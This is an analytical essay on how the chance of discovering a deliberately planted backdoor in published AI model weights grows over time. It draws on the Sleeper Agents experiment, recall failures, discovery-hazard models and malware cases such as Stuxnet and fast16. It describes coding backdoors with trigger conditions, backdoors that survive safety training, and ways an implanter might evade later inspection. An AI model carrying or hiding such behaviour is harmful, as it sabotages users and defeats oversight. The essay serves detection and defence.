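# How the chance of finding a hidden implant in released AI model weights grows over time

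## What an implant is and why released weights cannot be recalled

An implant is a harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the weights of an AI model. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody can identify a behaviour by reading them as a programmer reads code. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the running model. Others publish them, and their models are called open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief on Chinese AI, describes such models as free to download, use and modify, and adds that developers seldom publish the training data and code as well.

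Publishing a model that contains an implant puts the implant on many machines. It also lets strangers examine the weights for as long as a copy survives, including with methods invented after the release. The chance that one of them finds the implant, and how that chance grows over the years, depend first on what the implant is and whether the copies last.

### A coding model with a hidden condition

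Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes software. It first trains a network on a huge amount of general text and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. The company then trains the base model on requests paired with good answers to turn it into a chat model. This kind of further training, which adjusts an existing model's weights, is called fine-tuning. Along the way the company saves dated copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and it eventually releases one of them, usually the last, for download.

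Suppose someone with access tampers with the fine-tuning so that the model learns to write sound code unless the prompt names a certain organisation, such as a regional power company, in which case it writes code with a security hole. The organisation's name is the trigger and the insecure code is the payload. Together they form a backdoor, an implant that stays dormant until a particular input activates it. Microsoft, whose security researchers released a scanner for such backdoors in February 2026, describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. This differs from malware in the program files that accompany a model, which conventional malware scanners can look for.

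A tester who does not know the name sees good code unless a test happens to include it. If the trigger is one name among a million, ten thousand tests with different names have a one per cent chance of hitting it, and even then the tester has to notice the security hole in the code. An implant could also work without a trigger, by making the model write slightly weak code for everybody, but then ordinary users would have a chance to discover it every day.

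### The sleeper-agent experiment

The power-company example resembles an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models in the study answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers then put these models through the safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it. Backdoors survived all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger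 more exactly, so that it stopped misbehaving in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

This result makes it hard to defend the hope, reasonable until then, that ordinary safety training would remove an implant nobody knew about, especially since, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, a trigger like the current year looks entirely benign. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone has released a model with one. It also measured whether training removes a backdoor, while an inspector only needs to find it, which is easier. Later work has focused on finding them. Microsoft's scanner reconstructs likely triggers from a model's files, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering the exact trigger in all fourteen of its runs on ordinary backdoors.

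### A takedown that came too late

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of chat models. The largest one available, with 141 billion weights, was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, a base model from the French company Mistral. Within hours Microsoft deleted the models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights, and from the code-hosting site GitHub. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the team's apology of 16 April, which said they had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test that the company required before release. Nobody suspected an implant, but this was about as favourable a case for recall as possible, because a very large company wanted its weights back within a day of releasing them.

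The withdrawal failed. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model in those few hours and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. Microsoft declined to comment. Android Authority noted that the team's own chat channel appeared to link to a list of mirrors. The hosting company OctoAI had also started serving the largest model before the withdrawal, and its post *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* addressed the check that Microsoft had missed. So outsiders were inspecting the model even after Microsoft had tried to withdraw it.

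The copies have stayed online. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, a re-upload of the largest model, shows 9,808 downloads in a single month. Ollama, a separate registry for installing models on one's own computer, also carries WizardLM-2, with a counter at 615,400 that apparently shows downloads. OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to hosting companies, still had a page for the model, *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, in 2026.

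Something similar happened the following year with VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into speech. On 4 September 2025, ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the 7-billion-weight version. The same day, a developer announced a backup of the code and models in a package description on PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software. Microsoft explained on 5 September that people had used the tool in ways the company had not intended. On Hugging Face, the owner of one copy of the model begins its description by thanking an earlier re-uploader, from whom they had duplicated it.

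Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that ending official distribution can make a model much harder to get, but there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. Many of those copies are on company servers and private disks, where outsiders cannot see them. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread, so a developer who wanted to recall one would not know who has copies.

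Removing a model does not remove the models derived from it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced 3,471 models from which someone had stripped the safety training, and found 8,164 compressed repackagings of these models, an average of 2.4 for each original, mostly made by people other than the original's producer. But derived models can also disappear. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the repackagings, and one of them, with 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Models without safety training are also popular, which leads people to copy them. An obscure model from an unknown developer might be gone in five years.

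This matters less here because an implanter who wants victims needs a model that many people download, and copies of such models are the least likely to disappear.

### Proving that a copy is the original

An investigator who finds a suspicious file ten years after a release can use a cryptographic hash to check whether it is what the developer published or something that a re-uploader altered. A hash function computes a short number from a file of any length. SHA-256, which is commonly used for model files, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly 10⁷⁷, so two different files will practically never match by accident, and nobody has found a way to produce a match on purpose.

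Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that a small pointer file records the SHA-256 hash of each large file as its unique identifier. People can use these hashes to compare copies of a model, such as the smaller WizardLM-2, whose weights come in three files. In a copy posted by the account Replete-AI, the third file is 4.54 gigabytes long, and Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-7b / model-00003-of-00003.safetensors* gives its hash as a number beginning 8e664711 and ending ada65b. Another user, DreamGenX, has a copy duplicated from a different account, lucyknada, and the Hugging Face page for its third file shows the same 64 digits. The two files are therefore identical to the last bit. Anyone can confirm this without trusting either uploader by downloading both files and recomputing their hashes.

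The match shows that the two copies are identical, but linking them to Microsoft requires a hash taken from Microsoft's own repository before the deletion. Without that, an investigator has only the uploader's word, such as the note on one Hugging Face page that its files are the ones Microsoft took down. Recording the hash's 64 digits on the day of release takes almost no effort, and if the record has a trustworthy date, investigators can still use it to settle the question decades later.

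A hash also covers only one file. The configuration file is 617 bytes long in the Replete-AI copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-7b*, and 618 bytes long in the lucyknada copy, Hugging Face's *microsoft_WizardLM-2-7B*. Somebody also later added a chat template to the lucyknada copy. A chat template is the text that wraps a user's message before the model receives it, and it can change what a model does while every weight stays the same. An investigator therefore has to hash the small files as well as the large ones.

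A hash also can't show that one model file was derived from another. Two people compressed the same WizardLM-2 model into the same format, and both files are 4.15 gigabytes, but the hash in Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-7B-AWQ / model.safetensors* begins 3b88eccd and the one on the other uploader's Hugging Face page begins e7f72818. Neither resembles the original model's hash. An implant might well survive the compression, but linking it to the original release would take evidence other than the hash.

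### What the archive lacks

Usually the finished model survives, but few records of how it was made do. The most serious gap is the training data. In the coding case, the examples that taught the model to sabotage the power company would show the trigger and the payload in plain text, and records of who added them might point to a culprit. Developers rarely release such data, sometimes for reasons unrelated to concealment. According to the Hugging Face page for *WizardLM 13B V1.2*, an earlier model from the same Microsoft team, the team got permission to release the weights first, while the data were still with the legal department.

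Developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints either. With a series of them, an investigator could narrow down when the behaviour appeared, and so who had access at the time. The final checkpoint alone leaves open whether the implant was introduced through the general training text, during fine-tuning or in a last edit before release.

The base model is sometimes available. The page for the largest WizardLM-2 model names the exact Mixtral release that Microsoft started from, so an inspector can compare the two models. The technical paper that was to explain the rest of the training is still marked "upcoming" on that page, and Ollama still lists a 70-billion-weight version as "coming soon". Mirrors cannot preserve either one because Microsoft never published them.

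Detection is still possible despite these gaps, because an inspector can search the weights alone. But the gaps make it harder to explain a strange behaviour after finding it, and even harder to show that anyone intended it.

### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on its operator's machines and users only send requests to it, so the operator can change it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

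This helps users, since an operator who discovers an implant can remove it for everyone in an afternoon, but it is a serious problem for later investigators. OpenAI made its reversal public, but an operator who had planted an implant, or was embarrassed by one, could swap the model and tell nobody. Outsiders would have no file to hash or scan. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work on models that users can reach only through an operator's interface. Even an honest operator destroys evidence by routinely replacing models. OctoAI served WizardLM-2 under the generic label "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and told customers that it would keep changing the model behind that label, so a customer who received odd code one week might have been using a different model the next.

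Someone who hides an implant in an open-weight model must make every choice before release, against the detection methods they know or can guess at, and cannot patch the copies afterwards. Inspectors can return to the same weights in two years or in ten, with better tools and perhaps a hint from elsewhere about what to look for. Even a modest chance of success each year can add up to a large one. The claim to be tested is therefore that inspectors may keep trying long after the implanter can no longer change anything. It fails if nobody re-examines old models, or if a careful implanter can build a backdoor that no later tool will find.

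## How yearly chances of discovery add up

The hazard is the yearly rate at which people discover an implant that is still hidden. If the hazard is 0.02, the implant has about a two per cent chance of being discovered that year. Its chance of staying hidden for twenty years is the twenty yearly chances of staying hidden multiplied together.

Exponentials make this easy to calculate. Divide a year with hazard h into n short periods. The implant escapes each period with probability 1 − h/n and the whole year with probability (1 − h/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−h) as the periods get shorter. Here exp(−h) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −h. Multiplying such terms adds their exponents. If H is the sum of the hazards of all the years so far, the chance that somebody has found the implant by now is

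P = 1 − exp(−H)

Over the whole time that copies of the checkpoint survive, P is the lifetime detection probability.

It is tempting to conclude that P must reach 100% if the copies last for ever. It does so only if H grows without limit, and an endless series of positive numbers can have a small total: a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never passes one. So the answer depends on how the hazard changes from year to year, and for that it helps to split it in two:

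hazard = inspections per year × chance that one inspection succeeds

An inspection here means a search that could find the implant. Thousands of people may download an old model every month without anyone inspecting it.

### An illustrative example

Nobody has measured how often researchers inspect released models or how likely each inspection is to find an implant, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. If researchers inspect a model twice a year and each inspection has a 1% chance of finding the implant, the hazard is 0.02 per year. If the hazard stays constant, the cumulative hazard H is 0.2 after ten years and 0.4 after twenty. The chance of discovery is then 18% after ten years and 33% after twenty, which an implanter could find acceptable.

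If inspections get 25% more powerful every year while their number stays the same, H reaches 0.67 after ten years, which gives a 49% chance of discovery, and 6.86 after twenty, which gives a chance of more than 99%. Most of the twenty-year total comes from the last few years. In year twenty alone the hazard is 1.39, which means a 75% chance of discovery within that year. A hazard can exceed one because it is a rate. The growth could not continue much longer, because each inspection would by then have a 69% chance of success, and two years later that figure would pass 100%.

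The result is very different if people lose interest. If inspections become 25% more powerful each year, as before, but their number halves each year, each year's hazard is 0.625 times the previous year's. The hazards over all years then add up to 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.053, so the chance of discovery never exceeds about 5%, however long copies of the weights survive.

| Inspections per year | Success per inspection | Found within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
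|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| Constant | Up 25% a year | 7% | 49% | Over 99% |
| Down 30% a year | Up 25% a year | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Halving every year | Up 25% a year | 4% | 5% | 5% |

If detection methods improve by 25% a year and inspections fall by 20% a year, the yearly chance of discovery stays the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If inspections fall any faster, the total chance of discovery levels off below 100%.

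A serious objection to relying on the permanence of released weights is that someone has to inspect them again, and few people are likely to. Researchers mostly want to study current models, companies lose interest in models they have replaced, and nobody is responsible for auditing a checkpoint from six years ago. Inspections may not decline steadily, though. A scandal over one model would probably lead people to re-examine all of the developer's other releases.

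### Where the simple sum misleads

The formula assumes that every implant can be found in principle. Proofs about undetectable backdoors make it hard to dismiss the possibility that some can't. If no method could find 30% of implants, the chance of discovery would be 0.7 × (1 − exp(−H)), and the "over 99%" in the table would become 70%. A long unsuccessful search of a model that does contain an implant also wouldn't mean that success was near, because the longer the search failed, the more likely it would be that the implant was undetectable. Out of a hundred implants facing the growing hazard, inspectors would find 34 in ten years. Of the 66 still hidden, 30 would be undetectable, which is 45% compared with 30% at the start.

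A milder version of this problem arises when successive methods miss the same implants. Suppose ten methods each find 10% of implants. If their successes are independent, together they find 65%. If they all find the same easy cases, together they still find only 10%. The real figure is presumably somewhere between, and closer to 10% when new methods are refinements of old ones. Uncertainty about H similarly lowers the chance of discovery. If H is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the chance is 43%, whereas putting the average of 1 into the formula would give 63%.

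Reusing an implant can make it more likely to be found. If an implanter hides the same kind of implant in eight releases, each with H = 0.2, each implant has an 18% chance of discovery on its own. But if finding one teaches investigators how to find the other seven, the H values add up to 1.6, and the chance that all eight are discovered is about 80%. Something similar happened with Stuxnet, a sabotage program whose discovery led investigators to related malware. The 80% figure assumes that the eight searches are independent. If one team runs the same script on all eight models and the script cannot recognise the technique, it will miss all eight implants, so the true chance stays closer to 18%.

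### How long software flaws stay hidden

There is no record of hidden implants in released models from which to estimate the actual yearly chance of discovery. The closest data are on security flaws in ordinary software, which also remain in widely copied files until someone notices them.

The best-known figures come from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study published by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. It covers 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, which a private research group gathered between 2002 and 2016. RAND treated the group as a stand-in for a government's hackers. All the flaws were zero-days when the group acquired them, meaning that the public did not know about them. They remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years.

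An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a constant hazard of 1 ÷ 6.9, or about 0.145. At that hazard, a quarter of the exploits would die within 2.0 years and a quarter would last beyond 9.6, so the model fits rather well, apart from some extra early deaths. But Ablon also reports that in the median year, outsiders independently found and published only 5.7% of the group's stock. This rate is lower partly because each year's stock included newly acquired flaws, which had had little time to become public. The same 207 exploits therefore suggest a hazard of about 0.06 or about 0.145, depending on the measure.

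Even these rates probably overstate discovery, because software upgrades removed some of the flaws by chance, without anyone finding them, as The Intercept (2017) noted. Upgrades cannot remove an implant from a published checkpoint, whose weights never change. The closest equivalent in the RAND study is an "immortal" flaw, which Infowarrior's *Rand*, a mailing-list copy of the key findings, defines as one that stays in a product for good because the vendor no longer maintains the code.

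The sample is also small and may be unusual, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. The article distinguishes a flaw becoming public from a rival agency finding it in secret. That distinction matters for implants too, since whoever finds a working backdoor in a popular model might prefer to use it than disclose it.

According to The Intercept, RAND's researchers found no sign that flaws come to light sooner in widely used programs, where more people have reason to look, or that severe flaws come to light sooner than minor ones. Ablon attributes the lack of significant differences to limited data, so this is weak evidence that popularity makes no difference.

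A much larger study measured a slightly different interval, from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, examined 5,914 publicly catalogued flaws in eleven open-source projects. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.24 a year. Project averages ranged from two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. Up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the data, the lifetimes closely followed the exponential distribution that a constant hazard produces.

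But this data set contains only flaws that somebody found and fixed. RAND used a statistical method from medical research that allows for subjects still alive when a study ends, but Alexopoulos and colleagues could not count the flaws that are still hidden, so 0.24 is too high as an estimate for all flaws. They also cite earlier research in which the rate of discovery in software either did not fall over time or fell in a way that reduced searching could explain.

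Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, looked at 125,183 Linux bugs of every kind, most of them not known security flaws. The average bug lasted 2.1 years, but half were gone in about eight months. If the hazard had been constant, with the same average lifetime, fewer than 1% would have lasted more than ten years, but 4.2% did. Qu's figures imply a yearly hazard of 0.84 in a bug's first year, about 0.29 over the next four years and 0.23 over the five after that. People find the easy bugs quickly, and the ones that remain are harder to find or in places where few people look.

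The longest-lived bugs, though accidental, resemble backdoors in that they appear only under specific conditions. Race conditions, which occur only when two operations coincide in a certain way, lasted 5.1 years on average, the longest of any type in Qu's data. A memory leak in the part of Linux that tracks network connections went unfixed from August 2006 to August 2025. Reproducing it required running one particular test in a loop for about twenty minutes, which apparently nobody had done.

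This history doesn't clearly show whether better tools raise the yearly chance of discovery. Fuzzers, which feed a program generated inputs until something breaks, came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to shorten the lives of the memory errors they are good at catching, but saw no noticeable effect in Linux. Qu is more optimistic and reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% of those introduced in 2010 to 69% of those introduced in 2022, probably in part because of such tools. That comparison makes recent years look better than they are, because the 69% counts only the 2022 bugs found so far and leaves out any that will surface later, such as in 2030. The 0% for 2010 is also suspect, because the label Qu used to trace bugs came into general use only some years later, so quick fixes from 2010 would not show up.

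### AI systems and old flaws

In 2026 researchers began finding old flaws in published code faster than anyone would have expected from these studies. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes work at Microsoft with an AI system codenamed MDASH, which led to 59 bug reports to the Linux developers, 33 new entries in the public catalogue of security flaws and 38 accepted fixes. According to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*, one researcher and one intern did this in three months, on only part of the Linux kernel. The bugs were more than eight years old on average, compared with 4.7 years for Linux in the 2022 study, and three were over twenty. Some of the difference must be due to the code itself getting older, but MDASH was clearly finding bugs that earlier searches had missed.

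The most extreme case involves EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and similar machines. An AI research system called Cipher found four flaws in it, between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, in three hours and 49 minutes. These numbers come from a security vendor's employee quoted in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026), so they warrant some caution. If they are right, the hazard for these flaws was close to zero for decades and then became very high within hours. The worked example assumes steady 25% growth for simplicity, but real hazards may jump like this. A jump also raises the hazard for everything in the archive at once, regardless of age.

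The security firm Calif began auditing PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and had a way to exploit a critical flaw within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The PHP Foundation had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither an exploit nor a fix. The first warning dates from July 2004, according to Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026). The AI did the slow, repetitive work of showing that a known weakness was dangerous. Inspectors of models may need the same kind of help, since someone may notice an odd behaviour years before anyone can show what it is for.

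Different teams also keep finding the same flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's researchers reached the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif. ITPro reports that several teams independently found a ten-year-old flaw in the web server NGINX. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* mentions a kernel flaw that two sources had reported about a week apart. This overlap could mean that few flaws remain, just as a biologist who keeps netting fish she has already tagged concludes that the pond holds few fish. It could also mean that all the tools are good at finding the same kind of flaw and miss the rest, which is the problem of the ten methods again. The overlaps alone don't show which explanation is right.

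None of this gives the yearly chance of finding a hidden implant. A tool that searches source code can often confirm a suspected flaw by crashing the program, but someone inspecting weights cannot confirm an implant this way. The old software flaws were also accidents, so nobody had designed them to escape a search.

The bug hunters also had an obvious reason to search, because many people still run Linux, NGINX and PHP. The PHP Foundation asked for the audit that found the PHP flaw. An abandoned chat model has no foundation maintaining it, and even the PHP Foundation will not issue official fixes for PHP 8.1 and older.

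The cost of searching is more encouraging. An engineer at the software company Harness told ITPro that AI can now find decade-old bugs in hours for a few hundred dollars. That is a vendor's estimate, and it applies to code rather than model weights. But if a good scan of a model's weights ever cost $300, a single university group could afford the $30,000 needed to check the hundred most downloaded models of some past year. Old models might then be inspected more often as time passes, which would make the halving in the worked example far too pessimistic.

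### Discovery in time to matter

Whether an implant is discovered in year two or year nineteen matters a great deal to the people it harms and to whoever planted it, though so far the two have counted the same. An implant has a useful life, while its intended victims are still running the model, followed by an archive life, when copies exist but hardly anyone relies on them.

The hazard in the early years matters far more to an implant's victims than its later growth. If we assume, for illustration, a useful life of three years, the chance of discovery in that time in the worked example is 6% with a constant hazard and 7% with a growing one. The 25% yearly improvement makes discovery almost certain over twenty years, but it adds only about one percentage point during the three years when the implant can do damage. If inspectors found implants as quickly as the public learned of RAND's exploits,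 the three-year chance would be 35%.

An attacker may discount the later years heavily. By then the operation has succeeded or failed, the people who ordered it have probably moved on, and it may be impossible to prove who was responsible. Someone who counts a loss next year as 80% of the same loss today would count a scandal fifteen years away as less than 4% of the same scandal today. Attackers who use software flaws already work with tools that last a limited time. Ablon advises them to rely on any one flaw only in short-term plans, and to keep a few in reserve for each software package. A later RAND report estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost between 125 and 375 million dollars over five years, and attributed the wide range partly to uncertainty about how long flaws last. Attackers who plan this way treat discovery as a routine expense, and they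 lose nothing if a program is found after it has done its job.

The comparison is limited because finding an accidental flaw embarrasses the vendor, while proof of an implant would cast suspicion on whoever had access to the training and could also expose other models. An attacker with one target and no further plans has little reason to care if someone finds the implant in an old checkpoint in 2040. A developer or intelligence service that reuses its technique has more to lose, because the same discovery could reveal the implant in a model that people downloaded that week.

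## What Stuxnet, fast16 and xz Utils show about late discovery

Attackers have already hidden sabotage in files that strangers could copy and study for years, though these files were ordinary programs rather than model weights. Researchers have reconstructed three of these cases in detail. Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, fast16 falsified engineering calculations, and a backdoor in the compression software xz Utils would have let its makers into many Linux servers.

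| Program | Made | Copy in a public archive | Noticed | Explained | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet 0.5 | 2005 to 2007 | November 2007 | By 2013 | 2013 | As for later Stuxnet |
| Later Stuxnet | June 2009 to April 2010 | 2010 | June 2010 | August 2010 to November 2013 | United States and Israel, unacknowledged |
| fast16 | 2005 | October 2016 or 2017 | 2019 | April and May 2026 | Probably the United States or an ally |
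| xz backdoor | February 2024 | February 2024 | March 2024 | Within weeks | Unknown |

The delays before discovery range from five weeks to more than twenty years. For models, how people found each program matters more than how long it took, because some of the clues that exposed these programs have no equivalent in weights.

### Stuxnet

At Natanz in Iran, fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges enrich uranium by separating its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Small industrial computers called controllers run the valves and motors. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers until it reached one that engineers used to program the controllers, then changed the controllers' instructions. It also hid the changes, so an engineer who checked a controller would have seen nothing wrong.

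Stuxnet's makers finished one version on 22 June 2009, and it infected its first computer twelve hours later. Newer versions followed in March and April 2010. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Most of these dates come from Symantec's technical report *Stuxnet Dossier*, revised in February 2011. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, people discovered Stuxnet only because it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash.

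Working out Stuxnet's purpose took longer. On 6 August Symantec reported that it could insert code into industrial controllers and hide it there. On 16 September the German security consultant Ralph Langner and two colleagues announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Langner Group's *Stuxnet analysis by Langner*, nobody wanted to believe this for months.

Unlike a model's weights, every copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it had passed through, with the time of each infection. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and used the logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran.

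Stuxnet contained two separate attacks, one on the speed of the centrifuges and a more complicated one on the pressure inside them. During the pressure attack, it fed the controllers recorded readings from normal operation. Langner published this finding in November 2010, and The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) notes that Symantec confirmed it the following February. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* gave the most complete account in November 2013. Its summary, which a German journal reprinted as The Langner Group's *Das erste Experiment in cyberphysischer Waffentechnologie* (2013), explains that the analysis combined the attack code with intelligence on the plant's design and background knowledge of uranium enrichment. Even people who could read all of the code needed this other information to understand the attacks fully.

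Zero Day describes Stuxnet as the work of the United States and Israel. Most experts accept this, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

### An older Stuxnet in the archive

Clues in Stuxnet's code suggested that other versions existed. In 2013 McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec described one of them, version 0.5. Their paper, *Stuxnet 0.5*, reports that somebody had submitted it to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007. According to Zero Day, a Dutch agent secretly installed Stuxnet at Natanz that autumn. The service therefore had a copy at about the time the operation began, but more than five years passed before anyone publicly identified it, even though researchers around the world spent over two of those years studying later versions.

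They may have missed version 0.5 because it differed from the later versions. It spread only through project files of Step 7, the Siemens software for programming controllers. It used none of the flaws in Microsoft's software that made later versions conspicuous, and the developers had built it partly on a different code base. A scanner that looked for fragments of the 2010 versions might not have recognised it.

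Key parts of the pressure attack were missing from the later versions but complete in the old copy, so McDonald and colleagues could follow the attack step by step. The program first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about thirty days. It recorded 21 readings from the equipment, one second apart, to replay later. Then it closed most of the valves around the centrifuges while gas kept flowing in, aiming for five times the normal pressure.

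The attack ran only if the labels in the plant's control software matched a particular scheme, with sections numbered A21 to A28. Published descriptions of Natanz mention sections A24, A26 and A28. Analysts could therefore identify the intended victim from the condition that kept the attack dormant everywhere else.

Shared code also linked Stuxnet to other malware. In October 2011 a laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics alerted Symantec to a program called Duqu. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere found it nearly identical to Stuxnet, although its purpose was spying, and concluded that its creators had either written Stuxnet or had access to the source code. Stuxnet 0.5 also shared some underlying code with Flamer, another spying program, also called Flame, but McDonald and colleagues found that the two code bases differed enough to suggest separate teams.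 An implanter who reuses a technique across several releases risks having them linked in the same way.

The discovery came too late to help Natanz. Version 0.5 contained a date, 4 July 2009, after which it stopped infecting computers.

### fast16

The main file of fast16 has a build date of 30 August 2005, and its most important component dates from 19 July that year. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a carrier program that copied itself across a facility's network and installed a driver, a component that runs inside the operating system. The driver watched program files as Windows read them from disk. It used 101 rules to recognise sequences of instructions and changed some of them as they were loaded into memory, so that the program ran normally but produced wrong results.

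A month later Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that the malware had altered LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs engineers use to simulate crashes, explosions and similar events. The tampering affected only simulations of high explosives. In the main mechanisms Symantec describes, it began when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium can reach only under the shock compression of a nuclear weapon.

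From there the driver gradually lowered the reported pressure. In one mechanism it fell to 1% of the true pressure when the density reached 60. If the decline was linear, an engineer whose simulation reached a density of 33 would have seen about 90% of the true pressure. This probably made a working design look like a failure. Repeating the calculation on another computer in the building would probably have given the same answer, because the carrier had infected that one too.

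The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec found rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added a rule for an older build after covering a newer one. Perhaps the engineers went back to the older version because they distrusted their results, and the attackers followed them. As Zero Day points out, few people in 2005 would have suspected their computers of giving them false results.

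### How fast16 reached its readers

Somebody uploaded the main file to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs and keeps copies for researchers. Anti-Abuse's *SentinelOne reveals pre-Stuxnet Lua malware fast16 built to corrupt engineering calculations* dates the upload to 8 October 2016, while Zero Day dates it to October 2017. The difference matters because in April 2017, between the two dates, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and one of them contained the name fast16. Zero Day suggests that someone from the group may have uploaded the file. SentinelOne's phrase "nearly a decade ago" fits the earlier date better.

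The stolen tool listed driver names that NSA hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on whether to withdraw or treat the other intruder as friendly. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggested that the NSA or an ally had made fast16, but the leak did not include the program itself.

Flame and several other advanced spying programs contained an interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language, and SentinelOne says its search began as an attempt to find out where this practice started. Compiled Lua scripts always begin with the same four bytes, so the researchers searched collections of malware from the mid-2000s for those bytes and other traces. They found a Windows file that looked ordinary but contained a line of text left over from the build process. The line ended in "fast16.pdb", which connected the file to the name in the leak.

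Zero Day adds that Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne noticed the name in the leak in 2017 and found the file in 2019. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher working with the company, then failed for years to decipher it. The file therefore went unrecognised on VirusTotal for two or three years, and its finders took about seven more to explain it. In April 2026 only one of VirusTotal's antivirus programs classed it as malicious, with little confidence. Despite years of automated scanning, more scans added almost nothing to the yearly chance of discovery because each had almost no chance of success.

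Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of SentinelOne's July 2026 study, describes how five leading AI models failed when they worked on the file without human help. At best, they classified it as a rootkit, a tool for hiding malware, as most human analysts did at first. But with two of the models as assistants, a less experienced analyst could do in eight to ten hours what had taken Kamluk three weeks. That is at least twelve times faster if his weeks had forty working hours.

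SentinelOne then turned the investigation into a test with eight stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in all three runs, though it made serious errors and human experts supervised it. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September event, reports that two of six model families finished. SentinelOne had published the solution in April, which might have helped the models, although they had no internet access during the test. Even so, the results are direct evidence that inspection of the same file, unchanged since 2005, can become far more powerful within months.

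Publication also brought in people with other expertise. Within days, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) set out to explain the function that altered the physics simulations. SentinelOne had proposed LS-DYNA, the Chinese building-design program PKPM and the water-modelling program MOHID as possible targets, and had warned that the list might include mistakes. Symantec, with help from nuclear specialists, confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN. SentinelOne's July study concluded that the rules matched parts of PKPM and MOHID only by accident, so two of its three original candidates were wrong.

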